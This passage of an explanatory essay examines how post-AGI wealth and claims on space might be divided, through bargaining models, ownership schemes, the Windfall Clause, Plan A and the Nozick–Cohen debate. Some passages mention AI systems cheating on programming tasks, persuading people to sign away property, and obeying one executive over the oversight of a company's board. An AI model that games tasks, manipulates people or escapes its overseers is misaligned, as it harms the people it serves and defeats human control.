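Investors might not believe that promise once the company became enormously valuable, so Bostrom suggests ways to deter it from breaking the promise. The company could spread its data centres across several countries. It could also give foreign governments cryptographic keys and design the data centres to run only while enough of those governments keep sending approval. If nine governments held keys and four approvals were required, at least six governments would have to withhold approval to shut the data centres down.

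The main protection against seizure of the company is political, because influential people who own shares will resist it. For the same reason, multinational companies bring in prominent local families as co-investors when they build expensive infrastructure in countries with unreliable courts. Bostrom also wants states and pension funds to hold shares, because a public that felt left out might turn against a company with only private owners.

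Ownership under the model follows existing wealth because people need money to buy shares. Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare the model with a project that the US government owns on behalf of its citizens. The coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything.

| Who would own the project | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the world, equally | 0 |
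| Everyone, in proportion to wealth | about 0.89 |
| Everyone, in proportion to present stock holdings | perhaps 0.90–0.92 |
| US citizens only, equally | about 0.96 |

The American project is the most unequal option because it leaves out 95.8% of humanity. Open investment is somewhat less unequal, and taxes on the profits would spread the money further, but the result would still be far from equal shares. The richest 1% of people own almost half the world's wealth, so if ownership followed wealth, they would get almost half, compared with 1% under an equal division. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, although governments and charities could buy shares for them. He argues that the realistic alternatives would give them even less, and that those who now hold power have little reason to accept a more inclusive project, such as one under the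 United Nations.

The comparison also overstates how much newcomers gain from open investment, because they have to pay for their shares. If the market already expects a company to be worth $10 trillion, newcomers pay a price based on that value, and the founders and early investors keep the gain. Opening the company to everyone spreads only the gains that the market hasn't yet foreseen. Those could be very large if investors underestimate AGI, but people without savings would miss them.

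Owning shares also would not guarantee access to the technology. The US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and owning part of the company would not have exempted them. Bostrom expects rival states to worry about such restrictions and to keep building their own AGI even if they own a lot of American stock. He thinks investing might make them hurry somewhat less.

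### Competing for position before AGI

If people expect resources to be divided according to the wealth or power they hold when AGI arrives, they have a reason to gather as much of both as they can before then. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* compares this to a game in which the music stops and everyone keeps what they are holding. Players would make reckless bets and oppose safety measures that might delay their profits. According to the post, AI 2040's own supplement on space similarly argues that people who expect a division by bargaining power will manoeuvre for advantage when they should be cooperating to reduce risk.

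A standard economic model of contests illustrates the waste from competition. Suppose equal rivals compete for 100 units, and each gets a share proportional to what it spends on competing. Two rivals will spend 25 units each, or half the prize in total. Ten rivals will spend 9 each, or 90% of the prize. If two rivals agree beforehand to split 80 units equally and compete only for the other 20, they waste 10 between them. Real competition can also produce something useful, such as power stations that a company builds to get ahead, but hiding dangerous results or skipping tests helps nobody else.

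Dividing resources according to what people owned on some past date would remove this motive, because nobody can go back and buy more. The continuity argument allows for a past date, but such a division would not be self-enforcing, because a party that has grown stronger since then will want more than its old holdings entitle it to. The two arguments therefore support different divisions whenever the ranking of the parties has changed since that date.

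Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks individuals should stop worrying about their position. His post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* describes rule by a few oligarchs as a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and abundance for everyone. Even under such rule, he argues, ordinary people would be fine because some oligarchs would be generous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Bostrom similarly calculates that if someone who owned 1,000 galaxies gave up 0.1% of them, every living person would get about ten solar systems.

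This may calm a well-paid programmer who fears joining a "permanent underclass", but it is less likely to calm a government, which can't rely on a rival's charity for its security. Bostrom adds that some people want more than others have, no matter how much they have themselves, and that a promise of solar systems may sound too unreal to stop anyone from making a desperate move. He thinks shares that people can watch rise in value would reassure them more.

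### Whether property would survive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI investor, used to tell people at San Francisco dinner parties that he wanted to buy galaxies, according to The Currency's *The connections that turned a precocious teen into the fallen Nostradamus*. In 2026, writers on AI argued over whether shares in AI companies could ever be turned into ownership of galaxies.

Sceptics point out that a property right is an entry in a government's records and has value only if someone will enforce it. The Aztecs owned a great deal of gold, but Spain had the stronger army and took it. An AI more powerful than any state could ignore human records just as easily. In *Dos Capital*, Yudkowsky compares relying on such records to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. AI systems might also respect one another's property but not humans', or persuade people to sign everything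 away in valid contracts.

Obedient AI wouldn't necessarily protect shareholders either. If an executive had an AI that obeyed nobody else, a board's legal right to dismiss that executive would mean little. An AI that cared about all of humanity might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was built. On this view, owning shares wouldn't give people galaxies, whether or not developers manage to control AI.

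Alexander agrees that nobody will own anything if AI systems develop goals their developers didn't intend. But he sees another strong possibility, in which the systems follow a written specification much as a good remote employee would. Under that specification, they would serve their users, obey the law and defer to some kind of corporate board, which might later include the government. Executives who wanted to replace this with personal loyalty would have to get past their safety staff, their shareholders and the state. They would risk prison, even though they could become trillionaires without doing anything. The people in charge would mostly be rich already and would have little time to design a new economic system, so money and shares might carry over.

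Critics answer that today's AI systems don't follow their specifications reliably, since they sometimes cheat on programming tasks. Critics also think executives could gradually fill key positions with loyalists, as Stalin did. Alexander replies that OpenAI's safety staff have repeatedly quit and founded competitors, and that a secret change to the company's models would probably take months. He adds that such a change would work only if the company were so far ahead that no other company or country could respond.

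However, a company's leaders might not need to deceive their colleagues. They could agree among themselves, and perhaps with a few officials, to use AI for their own benefit at everyone else's expense. Alexander's safeguards are much weaker against such an agreement, because the people who are supposed to object would share in the gains. The group might well keep the system of money and property because it was convenient, but it would need to honour only the claims of people whose support it wanted. A small shareholder on another continent would still legally own their shares but would be unable to enforce that claim.

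## Finding terms that the strong would accept

The company that could take 60 units by refusing a deal had no selfish reason to accept 50. It would have had a reason if it hadn't known whether it would end up with 60 units or almost nothing. The insurance argument for sharing among ten equally matched countries can therefore give selfish powers a reason to share too, as long as they agree before they know who will win.

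### Two powers and 10,000 units

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. Both know this and agree that each is equally likely to win. With a deal, each gets 5,000 units.

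The example assumes logarithmic utility, so each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to a power, whether from 10 units to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. The winner ends up four tenfold steps above the loser. An even chance of gaining those four steps is worth as much as gaining two for certain, which would leave a power with 100 units. Sharing gives each side 5,000 units, 50 times as much. The two powers would give up the gamble for just over 200 units between them, so the surplus from a deal is 9,800.

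If a power's chance of winning is *p*, the gamble is worth 10^(4*p*) units to it and 10^(4(1 − *p*)) to its rival. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after subtracting both amounts.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.80 | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
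| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Unless one side is certain to win, some deal is better for both than gambling, but it may be very lopsided. A power accepts an even split only if 5,000 units is worth at least as much to it as the gamble. The logarithm of 5,000 is about 3.7, and the gamble is worth 4*p*, where *p* is the power's chance of winning, so *p* can't exceed about 0.92. The same limit applies to its rival, so both accept an even split only if each side's chance of winning is between about 0.08 and 0.92.

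The powers can disagree about the odds and still make a deal. If each believed it had a 70% chance of winning, each would value the gamble at 631 units and would accept 5,000 instead. But this result depends on how much the loser would keep. If the winner would get 9,000 units and the loser 1,000, a power would accept half only if it thought its chance of winning was at most 73%.

### Powers with larger ambitions

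Suppose instead that each power values its last unit as much as its first. The gamble is then worth its average, 5,000.5 units, to each side. Together they would need 10,001 units to give up the gamble, but a deal has only 10,000 to divide. A deal therefore no longer leaves a surplus, whatever the odds. The table also includes a power whose satisfaction rises with the square root of its resources.

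| How satisfaction rises | Value of an even gamble | Surplus at even odds | Highest chance at which a power accepts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 100 | 9,800 | 0.92 |
| Square root | 2,550 | 4,900 | 0.70 |
| Linear | 5,000.5 | −1 | Just under 0.50 |

People soon gain little from more food or comfort. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists other wants that may not level off this way. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies simply to have them, or build ever more shrines to themselves. People with altruistic or ideological aims can also value resources almost in proportion to how much they get. And if rivals care only about being ahead, a tie is worth no more to them than an even chance of victory.

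These aims matter more as resources grow, because people who have met their other needs can put nearly everything they have left into them. Suppose a power values each tenfold increase in resources as before, but also has a project for which every extra 1,000 units is worth as much as a tenfold increase. It would accept half only if its chance of winning was at most 62%, compared with 92% without the project.

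Differences in ambition can also make a deal possible. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the economy booms and 10 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units after a boom, and she agrees to pay him 8 otherwise. Her average rises from 55 units to 66, and his prospects become worth as much to him as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6. Both gain, but a boom now leaves Annie with 130 units and Bob with 70, so their voluntary insurance makes the rich future more unequal.

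Like the two racing companies, even powers with linear aims have a reason to share if racing could ruin them both. But with a 10% chance of ruin, they will both accept an even split only if each side's chance of winning a race that doesn't end in ruin is between 44% and 56%. Logarithmic powers are much more cautious. Even if one was otherwise certain to win, it would rather take half than enter a race with more than a 7.5% chance of leaving both sides with 1 unit.

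However, dividing the prize doesn't by itself make AI safe. In a reply to finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum summary of the Forethought paper, Michael Dickens argues that if the two countries are willing to cooperate, they should agree not to build superintelligence until people broadly agree that they know how to do it safely. They could decide later how to use it.

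### Settling before the leader is known

Suppose the odds are even today, but next year's tests will show that one side has a 90% chance of winning. Nobody knows which side. Waiting for the results will cut the surplus from 9,800 units to 6,016, whichever side it is.

Waiting also reduces the expected surplus when one side already leads. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and next year's news is equally likely to change that to 95% or 65%. The average must stay at 80%, because if both sides expected the estimate to rise, they would already have raised it. The surplus is 8,409 units today, and next year it will be 3,689 or 9,577, an average of 6,633. The average falls because the amount the leader demands rises faster and faster as victory becomes more certain.

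The leader might still prefer to wait. If the two sides always split the surplus equally, the United States would get 5,789 units today. Next year it would get either 8,154 or 5,186, a gamble it values at 6,503, so it would rather wait. China would get 4,211 today but values waiting at only 2,981, so it can offer the United States better terms now. Any deal that gives the United States between 6,503 and 7,019 units today is better for both than waiting. Forethought therefore concludes that both powers should want the earliest possible deal, whatever the odds, if the winner can be held to it.

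*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, describes a related proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States and China would regulate AI jointly and raise the limit on its capabilities at the same pace. The group finds it plausible that China would agree, partly because China is losing the AI race and would gain from an enforced tie. America's agreement is harder to explain through self-interest alone. In the group's scenario, the American government fears losing control of AI, but the group also assumes that America makes only good choices.

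### Agreeing before anyone understands the stakes

An early deal commits people to a division before they know what they are dividing. Forethought compares them to children, whom we don't allow to take on debt or sign long employment contracts because they may not appreciate what they are giving up. Someone might sign away a share of space because they can't imagine wanting more than they have, and later realise how much they could have done with it. Unlike buying insurance and never needing it, that would be a mistake. If people can no longer earn a living by working, they will have little chance to recover from it.

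The parties could postpone part of the decision. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But whichever side has grown stronger by the time of a review will demand better terms, so both may race to gain strength before it.

They could also commit only part of the resources, which in the two-power example keeps much of the benefit of an even split. Suppose the powers guarantee each other 1,000 units and leave the other 8,000 to whoever wins. If they are equally likely to win, each would value its prospects at 3,000 units, compared with 100 under no deal and 5,000 under an even split. A leader with a 98% chance of winning would also accept this guarantee, although it would refuse an even split. So if the powers are as cautious as Forethought assumes, they can avoid the worst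 outcomes without agreeing on who gets most of the universe.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter on finm's post, proposes that the parties agree only on general principles and leave wiser people in the future to interpret them. This reduces the risk of bad terms, but each side would have to trust the interpreters to be fair.

A permanent division between two governments might also be a mistake, even if both understood it. Forethought thinks two systems would be better than one, because a single ruler could impose narrow values on everyone, while two societies could compete, trade and learn from each other. A commenter called OscarD worries more about wars and threats between the two, and would prefer that they build one superintelligence together and share influence over it. That would avoid dividing space into two camps, but the governments would have to agree on the system's values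 before building it.

### What a growing total changes

Eric Drexler, who writes about advanced technology, argued in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that the prospect of enormous growth should make rivals more willing to cooperate. Suppose two parties each hold 50 of 100 units. If the total grows by half and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 15 units, down from 50. If the total grows a thousandfold, the remaining 10% is 10,000 units, or 200 times what that party started with. With that much growth, many more divisions leave both sides better off than they are now.

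With logarithmic utility, going from half of the total to 90% is worth the same in a huge economy as in a small one, because it multiplies a party's holdings by 1.8 in both. A huge economy therefore doesn't remove the temptation to take more, but a party that tries to grab 90% of it puts far more at risk than it would in a small one.

Suppose one party can accept half of the resources or try to take 90%, and a failed attempt starts a conflict that leaves each side with its original 50 units. After 50% growth, a cautious party does better by trying to take 90% as long as the chance of failure is below 59%. With thousandfold growth, that limit drops to 8%. For a party with linear aims, which wants as much as possible, it is still about 44%. Growth therefore makes cautious parties much less aggressive but has a weaker effect on parties with linear aims.

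In the later essay version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler suggests that the logarithmic model overstates the temptation. Most people would be far more motivated to raise their income from $100,000 to $200,000 than to get a windfall of $200 million instead of $100 million, though the model treats the two differences as equal. He also stresses that rivals have to understand the prospect of such growth in advance, because if they expect ordinary growth, they will keep fighting over what already exists.

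Growth does less for people who care about rank. In the 2018 talk, Drexler imagines billionaires who stay on top and build starships, while the world's poorest have only orbital spacecraft. That may satisfy someone who wants to travel, but it won't satisfy someone who wants power over other people, and Drexler acknowledges that this desire remains a problem.

### How far tiny fractions would go

If the total becomes large enough, a small part of it could satisfy many people's aims completely. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, 5% of output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. They call the willingness to give at least such a small fraction "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. For an extremely rich state, whether it gives 0.1% or 10% might matter much less than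 whether it gives 0.1% or nothing.

The same reasoning applies to other aims that need only limited resources. For example, a government that cares only slightly about animals might allow factory farming while meat is expensive to produce in other ways, but ban it once the country is rich enough that the extra cost hardly matters. Forethought describes a larger trade, in which people with fairly conventional values would get the Milky Way and a smaller group that wants to create as much happiness as possible would get all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would have a future close to the best it can imagine, although their shares would be extremely unequal.

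Yudkowsky doubts that a powerful party will give something away just because it would lose little by doing so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he notes that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 simply because he can afford it.

Forethought estimates that billionaires donate about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. It treats this as weak evidence that people won't give away a much larger fraction as they get richer. But epsilon-magnanimity requires only a small fraction, so the figure is fairly encouraging for anyone who just hopes for a minimum. However, donors choose their causes, and nobody in particular is entitled to the money.

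### People with no chance of winning

An even split between two powers is very different from an equal share for each person. If the American and Chinese governments each divided 5,000 units equally among their citizens, each American would get about four times as much as each Chinese citizen, and nearly four-fifths of humanity would get nothing. The Gini coefficient would be about 0.85, close to the 0.89 for wealth today. The deal doesn't require the governments to share even that widely.

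By Forethought's formula, a country with no chance of winning values its prospects at 1 unit. It would accept almost any offer, but the two powers have no selfish reason to make one. Including it as an equal partner would cut each power's share from 5,000 units to 3,333 without making either one safer.

Even a small chance of winning would greatly strengthen the country's position. Suppose it had a 2% chance of taking everything and leaving each of the two powers with 1 unit, even after the powers had agreed to share. Each power would then prefer a guaranteed 4,217 units to keeping that risk, so together they could offer the country up to 1,566 units to give up its attempt, though it would accept as little as 1.2. Like paying off saboteurs, this bargain rewards countries for becoming dangerous, in this case by starting their own AI projects.

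In Plan A, other countries follow the rules in return for access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and part of the wealth. But *Introducing Plan A* says that including them "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI, and calls it "a nice gesture". These countries would therefore have little to bargain with if the two powers changed their minds.

Citizens of the leading countries have more leverage for now, because their governments still need their votes, taxes and work. If AGI will remove most of that leverage, they too should seek a guaranteed share before it arrives, while they can still withhold something their governments need.

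Everyone else would depend mainly on the powers' generosity. If each power gave up 1% of its 5,000 units, the rest of the world would get 100 units, five times what the two powers combined hold today. With logarithmic utility, each power would lose less than 1/200 of the utility it would gain from a tenfold increase in resources. A government that cared even a little about foreigners might agree, but one that didn't care would lose nothing by refusing.

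## Choosing what people are given: cash, capital or claims on space

A government that decides to share its gains can give people money, part ownership of the machines, or title to a piece of space. All three may make people equally rich at first, but they differ in who can later take the gift back. This matters if the government might come to regret its promise.

### Who could stop the payments

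Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control people would get over the capital that produces their income. The table runs from the least control to the most.

| Scheme | What a person has | Who could stop the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Nothing but the donors' goodwill | The donors |
| Universal basic income | A regular cash payment from the state | The government, or companies that escape its taxes |
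| State wealth fund | A payment from shares the state owns | The government |
| Universal basic capital | Shares in their own name | Whoever controls the companies, or a state that stops protecting shareholders |
| Personal capital with switches | Machines they can turn off | The same parties, but at the risk of losing the machines |

Charity could last if the owners of the robots needed one another's cooperation and made yearly donations a condition of it. But they could later agree to drop the condition, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement.

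Under a basic income, citizens influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate those companies. A state wealth fund can also vote as a shareholder, and it collects dividends wherever a company moves. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps pay for public services. In both cases the money passes through the government, so a fund protects people well if companies leave but poorly if the government stops caring about its citizens.

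Personal shares remove that intermediary, but they may give citizens little influence. If citizens own 30% of a company's voting shares and its founders own 70%, the citizens get 30% of the dividends but can lose every vote. A state fund with the same 30% might achieve more by voting as a block, since millions of small shareholders rarely coordinate. New kinds of company could let minority shareholders veto certain decisions.

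The last scheme would fit valuable equipment with a device that lets its owner redirect, shut down or even destroy it, much as strikers withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho include it mainly to show how far control could go, and warn that doing it badly would carry immense risks.

### Why not just give people cash?

People who want control over capital could buy it with their basic income. They might choose bonds, non-voting shares, slightly more expensive voting shares or a family farm. Those who trusted that the next payment would arrive could buy no capital at all. Trammell and Ho compare this to the older choice between cash and food stamps, and give three reasons why a state might still hand out capital.

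People may save too little or invest badly, perhaps because they are used to always being able to go back to work. Large investors may also do some things more cheaply, such as buying into private companies, which favours a state fund over millions of small accounts.

The remaining reason is that one person's shares may protect other people. If a few owners controlled all the machines, they could dominate everyone else, so wide ownership benefits even those who own nothing. Suppose a voting share costs $10 more than a non-voting one, and gives its owner $1 worth of extra security and everyone else $20 worth in total. Nobody would pay the extra $10, although society would gain $11 each time someone did. This seems the best argument for capital over cash, because it holds even if everyone is a careful investor. But it supports only capital that comes with real control, so it gives no reason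 to prefer non-voting shares to cash.

### Keeping payments in step with output

A payment that looks generous at first may soon be trivial. Suppose that in the 100-unit economy, capital earns 40 units and the public receives a payment of 20. Output then grows to 10,000 units, nearly all of it going to capital.

| How the law sets the payment | In the 100-unit economy | In the 10,000-unit economy |
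|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | 20 | 20 |
| A fifth of output | 20 | 2,000 |
| Half of capital income | 20 | About 5,000 |

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) makes the case for the last rule. It uses a simple model to survey the main proposals. In the model, production needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. The paper follows each policy through three stages: when AI is a tool, when it automates some essential tasks, and when it automates all of them.

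At the last stage, thinking is no longer scarce, because software can spread to whatever chips are available. Chips and robots become the bottleneck, and nearly all income goes to their owners, so inequality depends on who owns them. Growiec and colleagues conclude that basic capital would keep working, as would a basic income that is funded by a tax on capital and rises with capital income. The tax narrows the gap in dollars between rich and poor people, because the basic income gives both the same amount.

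A "token tax" on the use of AI models fares worst. It could reduce inequality at first, but its effect would fade as software's share of income shrank. This assumes each input earns roughly what it contributes. If a few companies could keep charging far more for their software than it costs to run, the tax would keep raising money. The economic model also shows only the direction of each effect, not its size.

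A 100% tax on capital income, paid out equally, would give people the same incomes as equal ownership of all capital. But Growiec and colleagues expect that people who still own the capital under such a tax would hide its value, move it abroad and lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits. Basic capital grows with the economy without a rule tying payments to profits, as long as people can't sell their holdings.

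Both policies work better if countries coordinate, because owners of capital have a reason to leave a country that taxes it heavily when its neighbours don't. A country acting alone could make companies contribute to a public fund based on their sales within its borders, since companies can't take those sales with them if they leave. It could also tax land, which can't move either, but natural resources now earn less than 5% of income, so even a tax that took all of that would give each person less than 5% of the average income.

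Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for joint American and Chinese control of AI, combines some of these ideas. The two countries would cap the production of chips and robots and sell permits to build them to the highest bidders. The state would share the revenue equally as a "Citizen's Dividend", but a small group would still own the machines. Growiec and colleagues treat this as a basic income funded by a capital tax, with the tax harder to evade because companies pay before they build.

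The dividend rises with the production of computing power. According to *Introducing Plan A*, it starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for falling prices, doubling about every four months. A dividend fixed at $25,000 would be less than 2% of the 2035 amount.

How high taxes must be depends on whether they are meant to preserve people's standard of living or their share of output. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an earlier period, when AI lowers the wages of the workers it replaces and raises the wages of those who build it. In their model, the tax rate on the builders must rise at first to keep the replaced workers at their old standard of living, but it can fall later. The rate must keep rising if the replaced workers are to keep their share of output.

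A simplified example shows why. The replaced workers used to earn 50 of 100 units. When output reaches 120, they earn 10 and everyone else earns 110, so restoring their 50 units takes a 36% tax on everyone else's income. When output reaches 1,000 and they earn only 5, restoring the 50 units takes a 4.5% tax. Giving them half of output would take a 45% tax when output is 120 and almost 50% when it is 1,000.

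### The Windfall Clause

Companies could also promise to share before any government makes them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract in which an AI company agrees to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The rate rises with the company's pre-tax profits as a share of world output. In the sample version, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything beyond that.

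O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they put world output at $268 trillion. The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profits. Divided equally among 10 billion people, that would be about $49 each. The money could do far more good if it went only to the poorest people, but the proposal doesn't specify whether to divide it by country, by person or by need.

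The contract relies on companies signing early, because once a windfall is close, signing would cost them hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that sees a 1% chance of owing $488 billion faces an expected cost of about $5 billion, and may think the goodwill of its staff, its customers and the government is worth that. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law allows directors to sign for this reason.

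In one variant, the company would issue new shares instead of paying cash when its profits passed a threshold. The shares would go to a non-profit body, which would then be entitled to part of all later profits. Another variant would cap what each shareholder can earn and give away the rest. At the time, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in.

More recently, AI companies have suggested taxes instead. As Jackson and Kanik report, Dario Amodei said in 2025 that sharing the gains would involve taxes "on people like me", and perhaps on AI companies specifically. In 2026 OpenAI suggested that governments rely more on revenue from capital, for example through higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income or lasting returns from AI. Unlike a signed clause, neither statement binds the company. Many governments have run basic income trials, but no country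 has adopted a permanent basic income, according to Growiec and colleagues.

Any scheme that pays out only once profits are huge may also pay too late. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a company with a monopoly on AI gains less at first than the replaced workers lose, so taxing its profits can't fully compensate them. Its profits become large enough only as AI improves.

### Selling the stars or giving them away

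Giving people shares of space would take nothing from present owners, and each share could be very large. *If the stars were given out today* uses an estimate of 20 billion galaxies within reach, with about 100 billion stars in each. Equal shares would give each of eight billion people two and a half galaxies. If shares were proportional to wealth, the richest 1% would get around 125 galaxies each.

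An auction would produce something close to that second division. Forethought points out that in a fair auction, someone with twice as many dollars can buy twice as many stars. Radio frequencies offer a precedent. Nobody could own them in the early twentieth century, and when someone first seriously proposed auctioning them, people treated the idea as a joke. The first American auction raised more than $600 million, later ones raised tens of billions, and companies now routinely trade the licences.

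The alternative is for a government to give every citizen the same certificate, which Forethought calls a "star credit". If these credits came to make up most of the world's wealth, old fortunes would hardly matter. For example, someone with 1,000 units of savings is a thousand times richer than someone with 1, but if each received credits worth 10,000, the first would be only 10% richer, at least until they started to trade. But if only the United States gave out credits, and only to its own citizens, most of humanity would get none.

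An auction can be fairer if the government shares the proceeds equally, as Plan A does with its permits. For example, ten people might spend all their money at an auction of 100 stars, with the richest person having 55 units of money and the others 5 each.

| | Richest person | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, with proceeds shared equally | 55 stars and 10 units | 5 stars and 10 units |
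| Equal distribution | 10 stars and 55 units | 10 stars and 5 units |

At the auction price of one unit per star, the auction and the equal distribution both leave the richest person with 65 units' worth and each of the others with 15. If each star later turns out to be worth 1,000 units, the richest person has 55,010 after the auction but 10,055 after an equal distribution, while each of the others has 5,010 after the auction but 10,005 after an equal distribution. An early auction carries this risk because people can bid only what they have now, which may be tiny compared with what the stars will one day be worth. Selling short leases would reduce the problem, because the public could charge more when each lease ran out.

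The third option is collective ownership of the stars. A public agency could run them, or people could decide together how to use them, perhaps with the help of AI. Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, an essay defending space as a commons, points to the Moon Agreement, which calls for an international body to manage the Moon's resources. Collective ownership would make it easier to pay for things that many people each value a little. But like a state wealth fund, it leaves each person dependent on whoever runs the agency. People would hold influence instead of property, and Forethought expects them to trade that influence too, for instance by swapping votes.

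### The scheme in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as part of a scenario that runs to 2040. The project's *AI 2040* announcement calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the team moved its ideas about space from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement because it didn't want to put off policymakers in Washington with the details of galaxy auctions.

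*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* describes a proposal to give people all over the world claims on space, which they could sell freely, perhaps after a waiting period. Through these sales, some people would end up owning other people's galaxies. The supplement also floats releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. Another idea is to set aside 10% for people who have behaved altruistically.

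Owners would have to obey some limits. Commenters on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the team's forum post, mention rules against slavery and torture, though the supplement says advanced AI may be needed to work out exactly what these should cover. One commenter thinks these rules are far too weak because fanatics could still waste large parts of the universe. Another replies that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values prevail. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) says the supplement also suggests that every probe sent to another star might carry an AI guardian to protect other people's property.

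If 1% of eight billion people qualified for the altruists' portion, each would get 25 galaxies from it, on top of the 2.25 that everyone would get from an equal division of the rest. Their total would be about 12 times an ordinary share. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* expresses doubt that this arrangement would stop people from piling up wealth, and argues that the test would be unusually easy to game.

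Releasing resources in stages keeps something for people who aren't born yet and lets everyone correct mistakes between rounds. It doesn't make shares equal across generations, though. The first 10% would give each of eight billion people a quarter of a galaxy. If there were 80 billion people a century later, the next 10% would give each of them a fortieth of a galaxy. Someone who lived through both releases would have 11 times as much as someone born in between.

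The same post suggests leaving more of space for later. People would divide everything within 1,000 light-years now, and a future contest or civic process would assign each further shell, 1,000 light-years thick. If stars were evenly spread, the second shell would hold seven times as many stars as the first region. Copying would be a problem here too, and the post suggests counting all of a person's clones as one. That wouldn't stop a family from having many children before each shell is assigned, and each child would have as good a claim as anyone else.

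## Whether free trade would undo an equal start

Even if everyone received the same claim on space, the claims would stay equal only until people began to trade them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick used a story about the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain to argue that no equal division could last without constant interference in people's choices.

### Chamberlain and the fans

Weltman (2024), in *Robert Nozick’s “Wilt Chamberlain” Argument for Libertarianism*, retells the story of Chamberlain, whose contract gives him 25 cents from every ticket. A million people come to watch him in one season, which leaves him $250,000 richer and each fan 25 cents poorer. If everyone had started with $10,000, Chamberlain would now have 26 times as much as a fan. The fans had a right to their money and chose to spend it this way, and people who stayed at home have exactly what they had before,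 so it is hard to say who has been wronged. To keep everyone equal, the government would have to forbid the contract or take the money as soon as Chamberlain earned it, and Nozick considers both unjust.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen tries to refute this argument in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1995), and a blog post, *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005), explains his reply. Someone who will pay 25 cents to see Chamberlain play may not want him to have the power that $250,000 brings. Buying a ticket doesn't show otherwise, because one fan who stays away changes almost nothing. Suppose each fan gets $1 worth of pleasure from the season, after paying for the ticket, but would give $2 to avoid living alongside someone so rich. A fan who stays at home loses that pleasure and reduces Chamberlain's fortune by only 25 cents. Everyone therefore goes, and each fan ends up $1 worse off than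 if no one had gone. Cohen suggests that voters could approve a tax that limits differences in wealth, so that fans can buy tickets without endangering the equality they value.

Cohen also denies that the people who stayed at home are unaffected. What someone can do with $10,000 depends on what others own. It may be enough to rent an apartment when the neighbours have $10,000 too, but not once Chamberlain has bought the whole street and raised the rents. His children may inherit the buildings, so people who aren't born yet also have a stake in the contract.

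Nozick accepts that if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge thirsty people whatever they will pay. A person who bought every source of energy within reach in space would be in much the same position. Accepting this limit means that free exchange does not make every outcome acceptable, so the remaining question is how much concentration does serious harm.

Chamberlain became rich because he had a rare talent. AGI would make most talents cheap, though people may still pay to watch other people play. Most trade would be in capital and claims on space, and that trade could undo an equal division even if no one had a rare talent.

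### Selling early or too cheaply

Suppose a claim pays $1,000 a year forever. It is worth $10,000 to someone who wants a 10% return for waiting and $25,000 to someone content with 4%. Both gain if the less patient person sells it to the more patient one for $15,000.

If all the payments were delayed by a century, the claim would be worth 73 cents to the impatient owner and $495 to the patient buyer. Claims on distant stars may pay nothing for much longer, so a few patient buyers could collect a great many of them for very little. People who expect to live for thousands of years or who have a secure income might be less willing to sell, but they could still lose a claim by selling it during a single decade when they were impatient.

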